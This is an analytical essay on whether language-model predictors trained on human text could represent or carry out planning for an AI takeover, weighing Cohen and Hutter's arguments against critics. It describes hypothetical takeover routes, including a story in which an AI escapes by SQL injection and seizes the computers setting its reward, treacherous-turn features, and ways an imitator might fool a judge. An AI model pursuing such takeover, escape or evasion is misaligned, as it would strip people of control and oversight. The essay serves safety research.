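# Can a predictor trained on human behaviour represent dangerous planning that its data never shows?

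## What does it mean for a predictor to represent dangerous planning?

A large language model begins as a predictor, a system trained only to raise the probability it assigns to whatever came next in its data. Most of that data is text that people wrote, so a good predictor has to model people, including how they try to get what they want. But no one in this record of human behaviour has ever achieved a *takeover*, meaning control over humanity so complete that people can no longer defend themselves. AI safety researchers disagree about whether a system trained only on that record could contain a workable plan for a takeover, or carry one out.

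In a 2019 post, "Imitation learning considered unsafe?", the AI researcher David Krueger suggested that a learner biased toward simple explanations might copy human planning without its human limits. The main reply, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), answers Krueger's argument and five others, and concludes that advanced imitators of humans would probably not cause human extinction.

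### The prediction score

Training goes through the data one context at a time. The network receives a stretch of data, such as the first half of a sentence, and returns a probability for each possible continuation. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the continuation that actually followed. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that fix what it computes) so that this probability would come out slightly higher. Over a whole dataset the score is a sum,

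$$S = \sum_i \log_2 p(x_i \mid c_i),$$

where $c_i$ is a context in the data and $x_i$ is what came next. Probabilities never exceed 1, so the score never exceeds 0, and closer to 0 is better.

Suppose the data contains the context "The treasurer was short of money, so she ..." ten times, followed nine times by "borrowed" and once by "stole". Four predictors would score like this:

| Probability of "borrowed" | Probability of "stole" | Score over the ten cases |
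| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −10.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −4.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −6.77 |
| 1 | 0 | −∞ |

A predictor scores best when its probabilities match the actual frequencies. If the treasurer steals one time in ten, a predictor that gives theft a lower probability scores worse on average, and one that gives it zero probability incurs an infinite loss if theft happens. Training on this score therefore leads the model to predict human misconduct at roughly the rate people commit it.

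Suppose the data never contains the context "The treasurer controlled every bank on Earth, so she ...". One predictor gives "resigned" a probability of 0.99, and another gives "stayed" a probability of 0.99. If both give 0.9 and 0.1 in the ordinary case, both score −4.69, because the sum has no term for the sentence about the banks. Each network will still return probabilities for that sentence if someone types it in. This is the normal situation for a trained predictor. Cohen and Hutter describe a procedure in which the predictor is trained on historical contexts and actions, then used to make predictions in arbitrary contexts.

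Inductive bias determines what a predictor does in cases its data doesn't cover. It is whatever makes a learner favour one explanation over another when both fit the data equally well. Suppose a clerk in the data approved every invoice he received, and all of them were under £500. "He approves invoices" and "he approves invoices under £500" both fit the record, but they give different predictions for an invoice for £5,000. A learner with a bias towards simplicity favours the shorter rule. Neural networks have inductive biases whether or not their designers chose them, because a network uses the same parameters in every context. The mechanisms it learns for familiar cases therefore also produce its answers in unfamiliar ones.

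### From prediction to action

A predictor becomes an imitation learner when someone carries out its predictions as actions. For example, we could train a predictor on an office worker's recorded keystrokes, then have a program type each keystroke with the probability the predictor gives it. The worker is the demonstrator, and the program now does roughly the worker's job. The predictor is scored the same way as before, but its probabilities now determine how often the program takes each action. If it gives "stole" a probability of 0.1, which was a fair forecast when it was only predicting, the program will now steal one time in ten.

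Commercial systems are rarely pure imitation learners. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all current cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learning agents that a penalty keeps close to a purely predictive "base policy". Reinforcement learning changes a system so that its actions earn more reward, whether or not a human would act that way. Cohen and Hutter's reassurance about imitation learners does not extend to reinforcement learning agents. They regard sufficiently competent agents that plan over the long term as a real extinction risk, and they want regulators to treat such agents differently from imitation learners. The dispute about absent data is thus about the base model, which is a language model after next-token training and before any other training. It applies to finished products to the extent that they inherit what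 the base model learned.

### Planning routines

A planning routine is a computation that takes a goal, the available actions and a model of what those actions do, and returns actions that serve the goal. For example, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, gave a language model a standard test problem called Blocksworld. The goal is a particular stack of blocks. The actions are to pick up, put down, stack or unstack one block at a time. The model of effects is a set of rules, for instance that the arm can lift a block only if the arm is empty and nothing sits on top of the block. A plan is a sequence of permitted moves from the starting arrangement to the finished stack.

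A routine can meet this definition without being dangerous. The danger depends on its inputs and on what happens to its output. Cohen and Hutter imagine a routine whose goal is to manufacture computers and whose available actions are keystrokes that send emails and spend money from a bank account. The routine only returns a list of keystrokes, so no computers are made until something presses the keys. Planning would be dangerous, in the sense that matters for takeover, if a routine like this had a goal that a takeover would serve and a model of the world good enough to find the steps.

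Scoring a predictor one word at a time does not rule out such routines. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) starts from the puzzle that models trained on this seemingly short-sighted objective solve problems that seem to need forethought. The objective is less short-sighted than it looks, because the logarithms of the probabilities of successive words add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole text. A predictor that misjudges where a paragraph is heading therefore scores worse on the words that follow. This does not settle whether it needs a planning routine to judge the paragraph's direction well.

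Researchers also use "planning" for other things, and their findings about those may not apply to dangerous planning. Nainani and Watts (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, say a model plans when it selects a later word in advance and writes towards it, as a poet does with a rhyme. They found that a small model, Gemma-2-2B, switched between planning and improvising on similar coding tasks, and even from one token to the next. A system could often select words in advance like this without ever computing a plan for anything outside the text.

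*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test, in which an agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. The paper reports all three in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Simple classifiers could read the network's intended moves from its internal activity. The network changed its intended route when the obvious one was blocked, and its behaviour changed to match when the researchers altered its internal plan. The network was trained by reinforcement learning, so the result is only weak evidence about predictors. But a planning routine alone would not meet this test, because it can run to the end without its result influencing any action.

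### Four senses of "represent"

Much of the disagreement is about what "represent" means. Suppose a bookkeeper pays invoices from a supplier that does not exist. A juror who knows what such a fraud is and can tell it from an honest mistake has the *concept*. A novelist who can work out the details, such as which approvals to avoid and how large an invoice can be before anyone looks at it, has the *capacity* to compute a plan. A detective who has watched a particular bookkeeper run up debts expects a false invoice before the end of the month. She is making a *prediction*, because she assigns the fraud a significant probability in that context. Only the bookkeeper who commits the fraud has the *aim*, because he chooses each ledger entry in order to get the money.

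Someone can have one of these without the others. The juror may not know how to evade an audit. The novelist may think that nobody at his own firm would try it. The detective may have seen the trick so often that she can predict it without being able to invent it. An incompetent embezzler has the aim but very little capacity.

Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference between prediction and aim by comparing a shopper's list with the list a detective makes while following him round the shop. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, when list and basket disagree, the detective corrects his list and the shopper corrects the basket. Training on the prediction score treats a network like the detective's list, changing its probabilities when they disagree with the data. But prediction can still cause harm when a system acts on it, as an imitation learner does. If a machine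 types whatever the network predicts an embezzling bookkeeper would type, the firm pays the false invoice even though nothing in the system aims to embezzle.

Trained networks show the same separations. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) examined Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each of the model's internal states as a sum of a few "features" out of millions. They found features for deception and for power-seeking, including treacherous turns, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop. Turning such features up or down changed what the model wrote. The team cautioned against reading too much into the existence of these features, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. This caution seems right. Claude 3 Sonnet had also received further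 training after it was trained to predict text, so the study is good evidence that a language model can hold the concept of a power grab, but weak evidence about anything else.

Emami and colleagues found a sharper split between the information a network holds and what it predicts. They trained Gemma 2 9B, a language model that already followed instructions, on efficient solutions to Blocksworld puzzles produced by a conventional planning program. The network then solved nearly all new puzzles of the same size. At a random point in each solution, a simple classifier reading the network's internal activity could tell permitted moves from forbidden ones almost perfectly. But the network's probabilities ranked every permitted move above every forbidden one in only 9% of test puzzles, and in 4% for a second domain about delivering packages by air. After training on random sequences of permitted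 moves, the figures were 80% and 82%.

The likely reason is that efficient solutions contain no pointless moves. Training on them does not reward a network for giving a legal but pointless move more probability than an illegal one, even where its internal activity distinguishes the two. These are toy problems, and the team did not test whether the network uses the information that the classifiers detected. Still, the result shows that a predictor may hold a good deal of information about a kind of action even when it gives that action almost no probability.

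### The argument from absence

The argument from absence can now be stated in steps.

1. No human has ever achieved a takeover, so the behaviour in the data includes none.
2. The training score depends only on the probabilities that the predictor gives, in contexts that occur in the data, to what happened next.
3. Representing takeover planning therefore never improves the score.
4. Training does not produce what never improves the score.
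5. So the trained predictor does not represent takeover planning.
6. So an imitation learner built on that predictor will not attempt a takeover.

Premise 1 is about what people did, so "represent" has to be read there in the sense of prediction. As a claim about the concept, the premise would be false, because histories of conquest and novels about rebellious machines describe takeovers or attempts at them, and a predictor that could not follow such texts would score worse on them. Premise 2 is a fact about the score and does not depend on what "represent" means.

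Whether premise 3 is true depends on which sense of "represent" is meant. In the prediction sense, it is true within the contexts the data covers. If anything it is too weak there, because any probability the predictor gives to a takeover is taken from what people actually did, which worsens its training score. Outside those contexts, its predictions don't affect the score, as with the treasurer and the banks. In the capacity sense, the premise also requires that no ability that helps predict ordinary human planning could be used to plan a takeover. This is not at all obvious, since the data is full of generals and company founders making plans, and a general-purpose planning routine might help predict them. In the aim sense, the premise requires that a system with its own goals could not predict well as a means to them.

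Premise 4 is a claim about inductive bias, and the argument depends on it more than it may seem to. The score does not rule out anything that does not worsen it, and it leaves some predictions undetermined, so something else must determine them. The premise holds only if the learner's bias excludes whatever is not needed for a good score. The argument needs this premise for capacity and aim, and also for prediction in contexts that the data lacks.

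The last step needs a weaker claim than step 5 states. An imitation learner chooses actions according to the probabilities it assigns them. If it gives no appreciable probability to the actions that make up a takeover in any context it will actually meet, it will not take them, whatever it knows or could compute. In that case, having the concept of a takeover is harmless, and so is a capacity to plan one that never affects the output. An aim matters because it could shift the probabilities in just those situations where a takeover would serve it.

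So the argument misleads a reader who accepts premise 1 as a claim about prediction but then takes step 5 as a claim about capacity. Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't depend on this change of meaning, because it concerns only behaviour. They argue that a takeover would be easy to tell apart from anything a human has done, and that a good imitator is hard to tell apart from a human. They can accept that the imitator contains a routine for ordinary human planning. But they need to assume that an imitator that is good on its data stays good in the unfamiliar situations where a takeover would first become possible.

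## Does the absence of takeover from the data show that a good imitator would not attempt it?

Before considering specific ways an imitator might go wrong, Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced imitation learner would very probably not gain total control over humanity and then cause or allow human extinction. No human has ever gained such control, and very few humans who had it would accept extinction. An imitator that did both would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human and easy to tell apart from one, whereas advanced imitation learners will probably imitate humans well.

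Cohen and Hutter's argument is partly about the burden of proof. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from humans, which they regard as a safe target in itself, so they ask anyone who predicts a catastrophe to show that every step leading to it is plausible. This demand is fair if the imitator also imitates humans well in situations where a takeover would be possible.

The claims about control and about extinction rest on different kinds of evidence. It is a historical fact that no human has gained total control, while the claim that few would accept extinction is a forecast about people in a position nobody has held. The forecast is fairly safe, since they would be accepting their own deaths and those of their families, but it doesn't rule out a takeover that leaves people alive. Most rulers have wanted subjects. An imitator that seized power in order to rule would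 still be doing something no human has done, but it isn't hard to imagine human motives leading to it. The question of takeover therefore depends almost entirely on what we can infer from the history.

### Ability and willingness

Vasco Grilo posted a draft of Cohen and Hutter's paper to the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, in April 2024, before *AI Magazine* published the paper in November 2025. Matthew Barnett replied that he agreed with the conclusion but found the argument weak. He wrote that humans have never taken total control because none of them ever could, so the fact that they haven't is no evidence of whether any of them would. He added that we have "zero data" on what people do when they suddenly gain that much power.

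Bayes' rule makes the objection precise. One hypothesis about a person is that he would take total control if it came within his reach, and another is that he would decline it. If it never comes within his reach, a history without takeovers has probability 1 under both hypotheses. The history then doesn't change the odds between them, so even thousands of years without a takeover are no evidence of restraint.

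Barnett is right about this, though "zero data" is a little too strong. People have often been in a position to take control of a single country. George Washington resigned his command in 1783, when he might have used the army to stay in power, and Napoleon used his soldiers to overthrow the French government in 1799. So the record contains some evidence about whether people are willing to seize power, but it is mixed, and an imitator that learned from it would make mixed predictions.

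Grilo answered that most people lack the desire for control as well as the ability to take it. Someone who received $10 million would not take large risks to turn it into $10 trillion, because extra money matters less to a person who already has plenty. People also tend to gain power gradually, so an imitator that gained a great deal of it overnight would not be acting like a human. He also expected many imitators to exist at once, none of them far enough ahead to subjugate the rest.

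Barnett accepted that an imitator would probably share our diminishing interest in more wealth, which would make it less likely to gamble. But he thought that people gain power gradually because they can't gain it faster. He would be surprised if fewer than a tenth of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent, assuming they could keep it and spend it. His figure is a guess, and so is Grilo's contrary view that very few people would take the money.

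Grilo's point about diminishing returns is more relevant to imitation than the others, because it is about motives that an imitator would copy. It is strongest for people who want comfort and security, and weaker for revolutionaries and founders of religions, whose causes can always use more power. The point about many competing imitators may well be correct, but it would apply equally to systems that imitate nobody. It is a reason to expect a takeover to fail, but little evidence about whether a good imitator would attempt one.

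The psychologist Geoffrey Miller asked more directly about the minority, such as religious extremists and radical environmental activists who have called for mass death or human extinction. An imitator of such people could be an extinction risk. Grilo replied that these groups will not train the most powerful models, and that the leading models imitate most people, who don't want either outcome. He also thought that few people who call for extinction would be willing to bring it about themselves.

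But *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a language model learns to predict every type of person in its training text, and that the context determines which of them it imitates. The model therefore doesn't learn an average of its writers, and a small group can get an imitation of its own members by writing a suitable prompt, without training a model.

Even without such a prompt, a faithful imitator would imitate people willing to seize control as often as they occur in the population. Suppose one person in a thousand would try to seize control if given the chance, and a thousand independent runs of an imitator get that chance, each with a character drawn at random from the population. The probability that at least one run tries is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. Real runs would not be independent, and the runs that declined might stop one that tried.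 Still, the rarity of such people is much less reassuring when a system runs in thousands of copies than when a single person has the chance.

Barnett thought imitators were safe because he doubted they would have godlike powers. An imitator with ordinary human abilities, in ordinary human circumstances, would fail to take over the world for the same reasons that humans have failed. He also warned against relying on a system's weakness in the long run. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives several reasons to expect an imitator to be more powerful than a human: it can draw on knowledge that no single person has, search through options much faster with specialised software, and exchange information with millions of copies of itself. Some supporters of imitation learning count on such advantages. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* proposes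 running a faithful simulation of a human faster as technology improves, to obtain a superhuman safety researcher whom we have reason to trust. But nobody has ever been able to think a hundred times faster than everyone around them, so the trust would have to come from a guess about how the person would behave in that position.

### Guessing what people would do with new powers

A more accurate imitator would not necessarily make a better guess. Write $D(c)$ for the share of the training data that consists of context $c$, $h(x \mid c)$ for the probability that the human does $x$ there, and $p(x \mid c)$ for the probability the predictor gives to it. The predictor's average shortfall from a perfect score, in bits, is

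$$L = \sum_c D(c) \sum_x h(x \mid c)\,\log_2 \frac{h(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c)}.$$

The inner sum is the loss in a single context, and the score multiplies it by $D(c)$. If a context never occurs, such as the one where the treasurer controlled every bank on Earth, $D(c)$ is zero and the score does not constrain the predictor there.

Predictions in rare contexts are almost as unconstrained. Suppose one context in a million puts somebody within reach of seizing a country, and the people in the data always decline. A predictor that gives seizure a probability of one half incurs a loss of one bit in each of these contexts, which adds a millionth of a bit to its average loss. Improvements elsewhere could easily hide an error of that size. So a predictor could score very well, and imitate humans well by any ordinary standard, while being badly wrong about the few situations in which somebody could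 seize a country.

Its answers in those situations would not be random. Suppose a provincial governor has always stepped down at the end of his term, in a country where the courts and the army would have removed him if he had stayed. He may respect the constitution, or he may step down only when he has to. Both explanations fit his record, but they imply different behaviour if the army were loyal to him. A capable predictor could use other evidence, as a biographer would, such as his letters or how he treated subordinates who couldn't complain, and it might extrapolate better than most people.

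An imitator that extrapolates accurately can still be dangerous, though. If it predicts that a governor would attempt a coup and acts on that prediction, it will attempt a coup, whether the prediction was right or the governor would in fact have stepped down. Cohen and Hutter's argument therefore depends both on the imitator extrapolating well and on the people it imitates being harmless when they hold new powers. An imitator could score well on prediction and still extrapolate badly, and Barnett objects that history does not guarantee that people would be harmless with those powers.

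A related theorem depends on the same assumption about people. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen et al. (2022) study an imitator that can refer decisions to its demonstrator. They show that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, they can bound its probability when the imitator acts instead. This compares the imitator with a demonstrator in the same position, with the same powers. If the demonstrator would probably have used those powers to seize control, the theorem does not show that the imitator is unlikely to do so.

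An imitator that cannot ask a human what to do when it is uncertain has to divide its probability among several actions. Cohen and colleagues note that a Bayesian imitator, which spreads its belief over many explanations of the data, gives some probability to unlikely actions in uncertain settings. They are concerned with reinforcement learning agents, which can seek out such actions and exploit them. A pure imitator only samples from its predictions, so it takes an action with a probability of one in a million about once in a million times. This is an advantage of imitation, but it depends on the probability being small in unfamiliar settings as well as familiar ones.

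### Could a judge catch the difference?

Cohen and Hutter say that an imitator which took over the world would be easy to distinguish from a human. Someone would have to draw that distinction early enough for it to affect training. In a comment on Krueger's 2019 post, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor considered training the imitator against a judge, a second network that learns to tell the imitator's behaviour from the human's. The imitator improves by fooling the judge. If the human could take over the AI laboratory by force but never does so in the data, even a fairly simple judge could predict that he probably wouldn't do it in a new situation either, so it could identify an imitator that tried.

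Taylor noted that this requires the judge to generalise correctly. She thought it would do so for crude ways of taking control, such as using weapons, but that there might be subtler ones. For those, she wanted a judge that could inspect the imitator's internal states and was at least as capable as the imitator. She reasoned that recognising a malign plan should be no harder than inventing it. Krueger replied that he didn't expect anyone to achieve such indistinguishable imitation to a deadline, and that he was worried about the systems people would actually build.

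Subtle takeovers are a problem because every step might be something a human would do, such as sending an email, making a purchase, offering a job or updating software. Suppose a plotting imitator is 1.1 times as likely as an honest employee to take each step. A judge learns almost nothing from one step. But if the judge sees a hundred steps and can multiply the ratios, the evidence favours plotting by about 14,000 to 1. This supports Cohen and Hutter's view that a completed takeover would be easy to recognise.

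During training, however, a judge is trained on samples of behaviour from familiar settings, where no takeover is under way. Because it learned from the same records as the imitator, it would have no reliable estimate of how often an honest person takes each step in an unfamiliar setting. It would have to estimate what this person would do with powers that nobody has had. Adding a judge therefore does not remove the need to extrapolate, although the judge may still catch the imitator's errors if the two networks make different mistakes.

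Language models trained on the prediction score do not normally have a judge of this kind. The score penalises differences from human writing that are too small for a reader to spot, but only in contexts that the data contains.

### Demonstration and description

All of this assumes that the data leaves takeover out. The data contains no successful takeover of the world, but it has plenty of related material, some of which demonstrates an act and some of which only describes it. A demonstration records the act itself, so a predictor scores better by giving that act the right probability in that context, while a description records somebody writing about the act. Julius Caesar's account of his conquest of Gaul is a description of war, but it is also a demonstration of propaganda, because Caesar wrote it partly to win support in Rome. A network trained to continue Caesar's text learns directly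 how an ambitious general justifies himself, and only indirectly how he wins battles.

Much human misconduct consists of writing, so the data contains the acts themselves. Phishing emails, forged invoices, blackmail letters and the programs hackers used to break into servers may all end up in a collection of text. After Enron's accounting fraud collapsed, US regulators published a large archive of its employees' emails. Records of coups include the orders that officers sent and the proclamations they read out on the radio. Spies who kept up deceptions for decades left letters and reports behind. A predictor learns to produce such texts in suitable contexts, as it learns to produce other kinds of text in its data.

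AI takeover, on the other hand, appears only in descriptions, and these are vague. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares anticipating a superintelligence to predicting the exact moves by which a superhuman chess program will win. It offers only a rough sketch in which the system plans, gathers resources and skills, gains influence through manipulation, bribery and hacking, and finally disempowers humanity, for example with engineered bioweapons. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) likewise found that researchers had laid out the pathways from loss of control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes". Someone who read all of this would understand what an AI takeover is but would not have a plan for one.

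But people have taken many of the steps in the sketch. They have bribed officials, hacked computers and manipulated the public countless times, often in writing. The data contains no case in which someone combined such steps to take over the whole world. So premise 1 of the argument from absence holds for the complete takeover but not for most of its steps.

How much this weakens the argument depends on whether predictors can combine parts they have only seen separately. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a generalist system may acquire skills it was never trained for by combining pieces of knowledge, and experiments in which models outperform their demonstrators test a version of that claim. If predictors can combine parts in this way, the absence of takeover from the data gives much less protection than the absence of its parts would.

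Descriptions of takeover also affect what a predictor expects of AI systems. Nobody in the historical record has conquered the world, but intelligent machines in fiction often try to. A predictor that predicts both kinds of text well can give takeover almost no probability in a text about a human politician and a substantial probability in a text about a powerful AI. Alignment writing adds to the text about powerful AI, which is why researchers have experimented with adding and removing material about AI misbehaviour.

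### An AI that takes itself for a character

A predictor might then treat its own situation as the beginning of such a text. Cohen and Hutter find an argument of this sort in *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a 2022 short story by the essayist Gwern Branwen. In their version, an imitator of human text infers that its recent outputs belong to the origin story of a superintelligent AI. It predicts that the AI in the story will take control of humanity and cause its extinction, so it does the same. They add that Branwen considers the scenario plausible enough to discuss rather than likely.

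Branwen's original system, HQU, came from an evolutionary search for agents that earn high reward, so it is not a pure imitator, although it also learns to predict text. HQU reads an old web page containing a dialogue with an evil AI called Clippy, detects a resemblance to itself, and assigns a probability of about 0.001% to being Clippy. It then calculates how much reward Clippy would get by seizing the computers that set its reward. The amount is so large that even a tiny chance of being Clippy changes HQU's choices. HQU begins to act slightly more like Clippy and treats those actions as further evidence that it is Clippy, so the probability climbs to 0.1% and keeps rising.

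A pure imitator would not multiply the 0.001% by a reward. It would follow the Clippy story in roughly one run out of 100,000. Feedback from its own actions would not raise that figure either, at least for an ideal Bayesian predictor. If such a predictor gives weight $w_k$ to each explanation $k$ of the text so far, then the probability it gives to a whole sequence of actions $a$ is

$$P(a) = \sum_k w_k P_k(a).$$

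This is the same as choosing one explanation at the start, with probability $w_k$, and following it to the end. In some runs an early Clippy-like action would make later ones more likely, but the formula already includes those runs. Real networks only approximate this ideal. When an imitator has tools, it also gets replies from web servers and other programs. It did not sample these replies from its own predictions, so they are new evidence and could raise the weight of the Clippy story. Even so, the runaway process in Branwen's plot is due in large part to the reward.

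Cohen and Hutter object that an imitator would have little reason to believe its actions come from a story about a superintelligence, because the better explanation is that humans on Earth produced its data. They think this could happen only if someone deliberately began such a story in the opening text. Somebody might do so, and they cite ChaosGPT, a 2023 program whose anonymous creator instructed a language model to destroy humanity.

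This objection is stronger for training than for use. Once a language model is in use, its recent outputs come from a machine, and the instructions at the start of a conversation often identify it as an AI. The model could therefore correctly treat the text as being about an AI. That alone doesn't lead to Clippy, since many AI characters are harmless and much of the writing about AI concerns ordinary software. But it makes stories about AI relevant much more often than Cohen and Hutter allow.

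Their other objection, which does not depend on what the imitator believes, is that the human author it imitates does not know how to take over the world. At best he will describe the strategy in general terms, enough for a character to conquer the world of the story. They ask the reader to imagine writing a story about a superintelligence while an internet terminal carries out whatever the character does. This would not endanger the real world, and they think the same is true if an imitator writes the story.

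### What a better-informed predictor would write

A language model has learned from far more medical textbooks, security manuals and court filings than any novelist has read, so it might be able to fill in steps that a novelist would leave vague.

But greater knowledge does not automatically make a predictor write better plans, because it scores best by reproducing the mistakes that writers make. If a thriller writer who has never broken into a network lets her hero guess the password on the third attempt, a predictor that substitutes a realistic intrusion will score worse. Beginning the text with a statement that the takeover succeeded does not help much either. Nearly every text that reports a successful takeover of the world is fiction, so the statement is good evidence that a novelist is writing, and a well-informed predictor would be better at recognising this. In cases like these, Cohen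 and Hutter's reply is correct even though the predictor has more knowledge than the writer.

The reply is less secure when no human author fits the context. A long document might show expert command of virology, network security and banking law. A predictor could attribute it to a team, since organisations regularly produce plans that no individual could, such as those for the Moon landings. It could also attribute it to one extraordinarily knowledgeable writer, perhaps an AI. Cohen and Hutter are right that no human or organisation has yet written a working plan for taking over the world. But the predictor could not learn from the data where this imaginary writer's abilities end. It might make the writer about as capable as a good human team, which seems the natural default, or it might give the writer all the relevant knowledge that the predictor itself has.

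Cohen and Hutter also picture an author writing out the whole plan, which an imitator connected to the internet would not need to do. Branwen's AI escapes by SQL injection, an old attack that enters database commands into a web form that fails to filter them out. Human authors can write an injection that works outside the story, and many security manuals include examples. An imitator could take one such step, see whether it worked, and then predict what a skilled intruder would do next. The novelist at the connected terminal could try this too, but she would soon run out of skill and patience. An imitator that could draw on a different expert at every step could continue for longer. It would still have to choose steps that advanced a takeover, and a series of competent break-ins would fall far short of control over humanity.

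## Does predicting people who plan require the predictor to plan?

An imitator with a planning routine could combine moves learned from many different experts toward a single goal. Training on human data could lead it to develop such a routine, because people plan constantly and a predictor has to anticipate what they will do.

In 2016 Jessica Taylor relayed an argument along these lines from Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk. A predictor could in principle forecast a person's behaviour by simulating him physically, but this would take far too much computation. A practical predictor would need a shortcut, such as working out what the person is trying to achieve, planning towards that goal itself, and predicting that he will follow the same plan. For example, when we know a friend is driving to the airport, we predict his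 route by finding the quickest one ourselves.

Her correspondent thought that a rougher model would be enough. People predict one another without simulating brains, and the correspondent expected machine learning to produce approximate models of human thinking, as it does of many other things. On this view, an AI can predict planners without a built-in planning faculty, just as it can predict the weather without a built-in weather faculty.

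Taylor answered that thinking consists partly of deciding what to think about next. Someone with a hard mathematical question breaks it into parts, and a bad choice of parts wastes effort. A predictor forecasting the answer faces much the same choice. She said shallow pattern recognition might be enough to predict a minute of human thought, but not two weeks of it. To predict long stretches, the predictor would have to choose what to compute at least as competently as the person plans, although its intermediate steps might look quite different.

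The two disagreed less than they first thought. Both accepted that a network might learn to plan without anyone building the ability in or understanding how it works. This is already a problem for the argument from absence, because planning can then appear wherever it improves the network's score.

Taylor was worried about a predictor that plans well but is mediocre at inferring goals. Suppose a sales manager has spent years raising his firm's reported sales by finding new customers. He may care about real sales or only about the reported figure, and his record fits both because he never had access to the ledger. Now suppose a predictor trained to imitate him gets that access. If it had only learned his habits, it would keep phoning customers. If it planned competently towards a higher reported figure, it would alter the ledger, which is a worse mistake, even though it could have predicted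 the manager perfectly throughout training.

Another participant replied, about a similar flaw, that a closely related model without the flaw would predict better, so training would favour it once the data included examples on which the two models' predictions differed. This is true, but no such examples exist for the manager and the ledger. Taylor was not fully convinced by the argument she was relaying. She thought that a very accurate predictor would be safe, and that the danger came from one that was only fairly accurate because its computing power was limited. If "very accurate" includes accuracy in situations the data lacks, then the predictor is as safe as the people it predicts.

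### Predicting a chess player's next move

Chess shows how much a predictor gains by planning. Suppose a predictor trained on the recorded games of strong players has to predict a grandmaster's next move.

A predictor of a chess grandmaster's moves hardly needs to calculate in the opening. Grandmasters have reached the same positions thousands of times, so the predictor can match each reply's probability to its frequency in the records. Later in the game, it can use general rules. For example, if the opponent has just captured a piece and the grandmaster can safely recapture, she usually will. A network can learn such rules from many positions and apply them to new ones.

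But suppose she reaches a new position in which she can force checkmate in four moves by giving up her queen. Giving away a queen is nearly always a blunder, so a predictor that relies on general rules might give the move a probability of 1%. A predictor that searched through the forced sequence would find the mate and might give the move 80%. When she plays it, the predictor that searched scores better by $\log_2(0.80/0.01)$, or about 6.3 bits. If this happens once in 500 moves, the average gain is about 0.013 bits per move. Search therefore improves the score, but so slightly that the predictor would probably learn many easier improvements first.

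We can't tell from a correct prediction alone whether the predictor calculated the moves or recalled a stored pattern. In the smothered mate, White gives up the queen next to Black's king, a rook has to capture it, and the rook then blocks the king's last escape while a knight gives mate. Strong players know this pattern by heart, and a predictor could store it too. We could test for this by adding a black piece that can capture the knight, so that the sacrifice loses the queen for nothing. A predictor that had only stored the pattern might still expect the sacrifice, while one that worked through the moves would not.

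The best forecast also depends on the player's strength. If a club player finds such mates only one time in ten, the best forecast for the queen sacrifice is 10%, even when the predictor's search clearly shows that it wins. If the winning sequence is thirty moves long and no human would find it, a predictor that gave it a high probability would score worse. So the score rewards searching about as far as the player does and estimating well what the player will miss. It does not reward playing the best move, though some chess models do play better than the people whose games they learned from.

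### Whether simulating a reasoner creates a reasoner

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a stronger claim in a January 2023 tweet, which Cohen and Hutter quote in their references. He wrote that if a system can simulate a human doing mathematics or means-end reasoning, it has the ability to do those things somewhere inside it. Means-end reasoning works from a goal to the actions that would achieve it, so he is claiming that a good enough predictor of planners contains a planning routine.

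A predictor plausibly needs the abilities of the people it predicts when the results of those abilities are hard to fake. To predict the total of an accountant's column of figures, it has to add the figures or do something equivalent, because learning how accountants write won't give it the right totals for new columns. Planning is less clear-cut because habits and general rules will predict many human plans, as they do in chess. The claim that predicting planners requires planning is therefore most convincing for people who plan successfully in new situations, where there is no habit to copy.

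Having the ability to plan is different from being like the people who plan. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the 2025 online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares a language model to an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a particular bar without becoming drunk herself. Being drunk would make her worse at the job, since she might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol. The supplement concludes that a model that produces kind words need not be kind, and that whatever produces those words is unknown and not very human.

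The comparison with an actress works better for states of mind than for skills. She can predict slurred speech while sober, but she can't predict an accountant's total without doing the arithmetic. Yudkowsky's tweet is therefore compatible with a predictor of ambitious people needing some of their planning skill but none of their ambition. That is reassuring about what the predictor would aim for, but not about how well it could plan. The actress also had a life and wishes of her own before she began predicting other people. A network starts with nothing comparable, so the analogy can't show that it has a hidden character behind its predictions.

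Cohen and Hutter call Yudkowsky's argument the Rational Subroutine Argument. Their version adds a step that is not in the quoted tweet, in which the reasoning routine discovers that it can best achieve its ends by gaining control over humans, and therefore does so. They object that this conflates human means-end reasoning, which is fairly good but a bit lazy and not laboriously optimised, with reasoning that would use every resource within physical reach. Predicting humans might require the first kind, they say, but anyone who thinks that simulating the second would help to predict events on Earth has to explain why.

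They consider another mistake more basic. The argument shows at most that the predictor contains a planning routine. As in their example of manufacturing computers, such a routine only returns a list of actions for the inputs it is given. The argument doesn't show that any part of the predictor would carry out those actions.

Cohen and Hutter consider one case where a planning routine would carry out its plan just by computing it. This would happen if the routine's available actions were writing values to the memory locations where its output is stored, and its model of the world covered the consequences. But a predictor of human reasoning does not need a routine with these inputs. To forecast an office worker's behaviour, it needs the worker's goal and available actions, not actions on the memory of the machine making the forecast.

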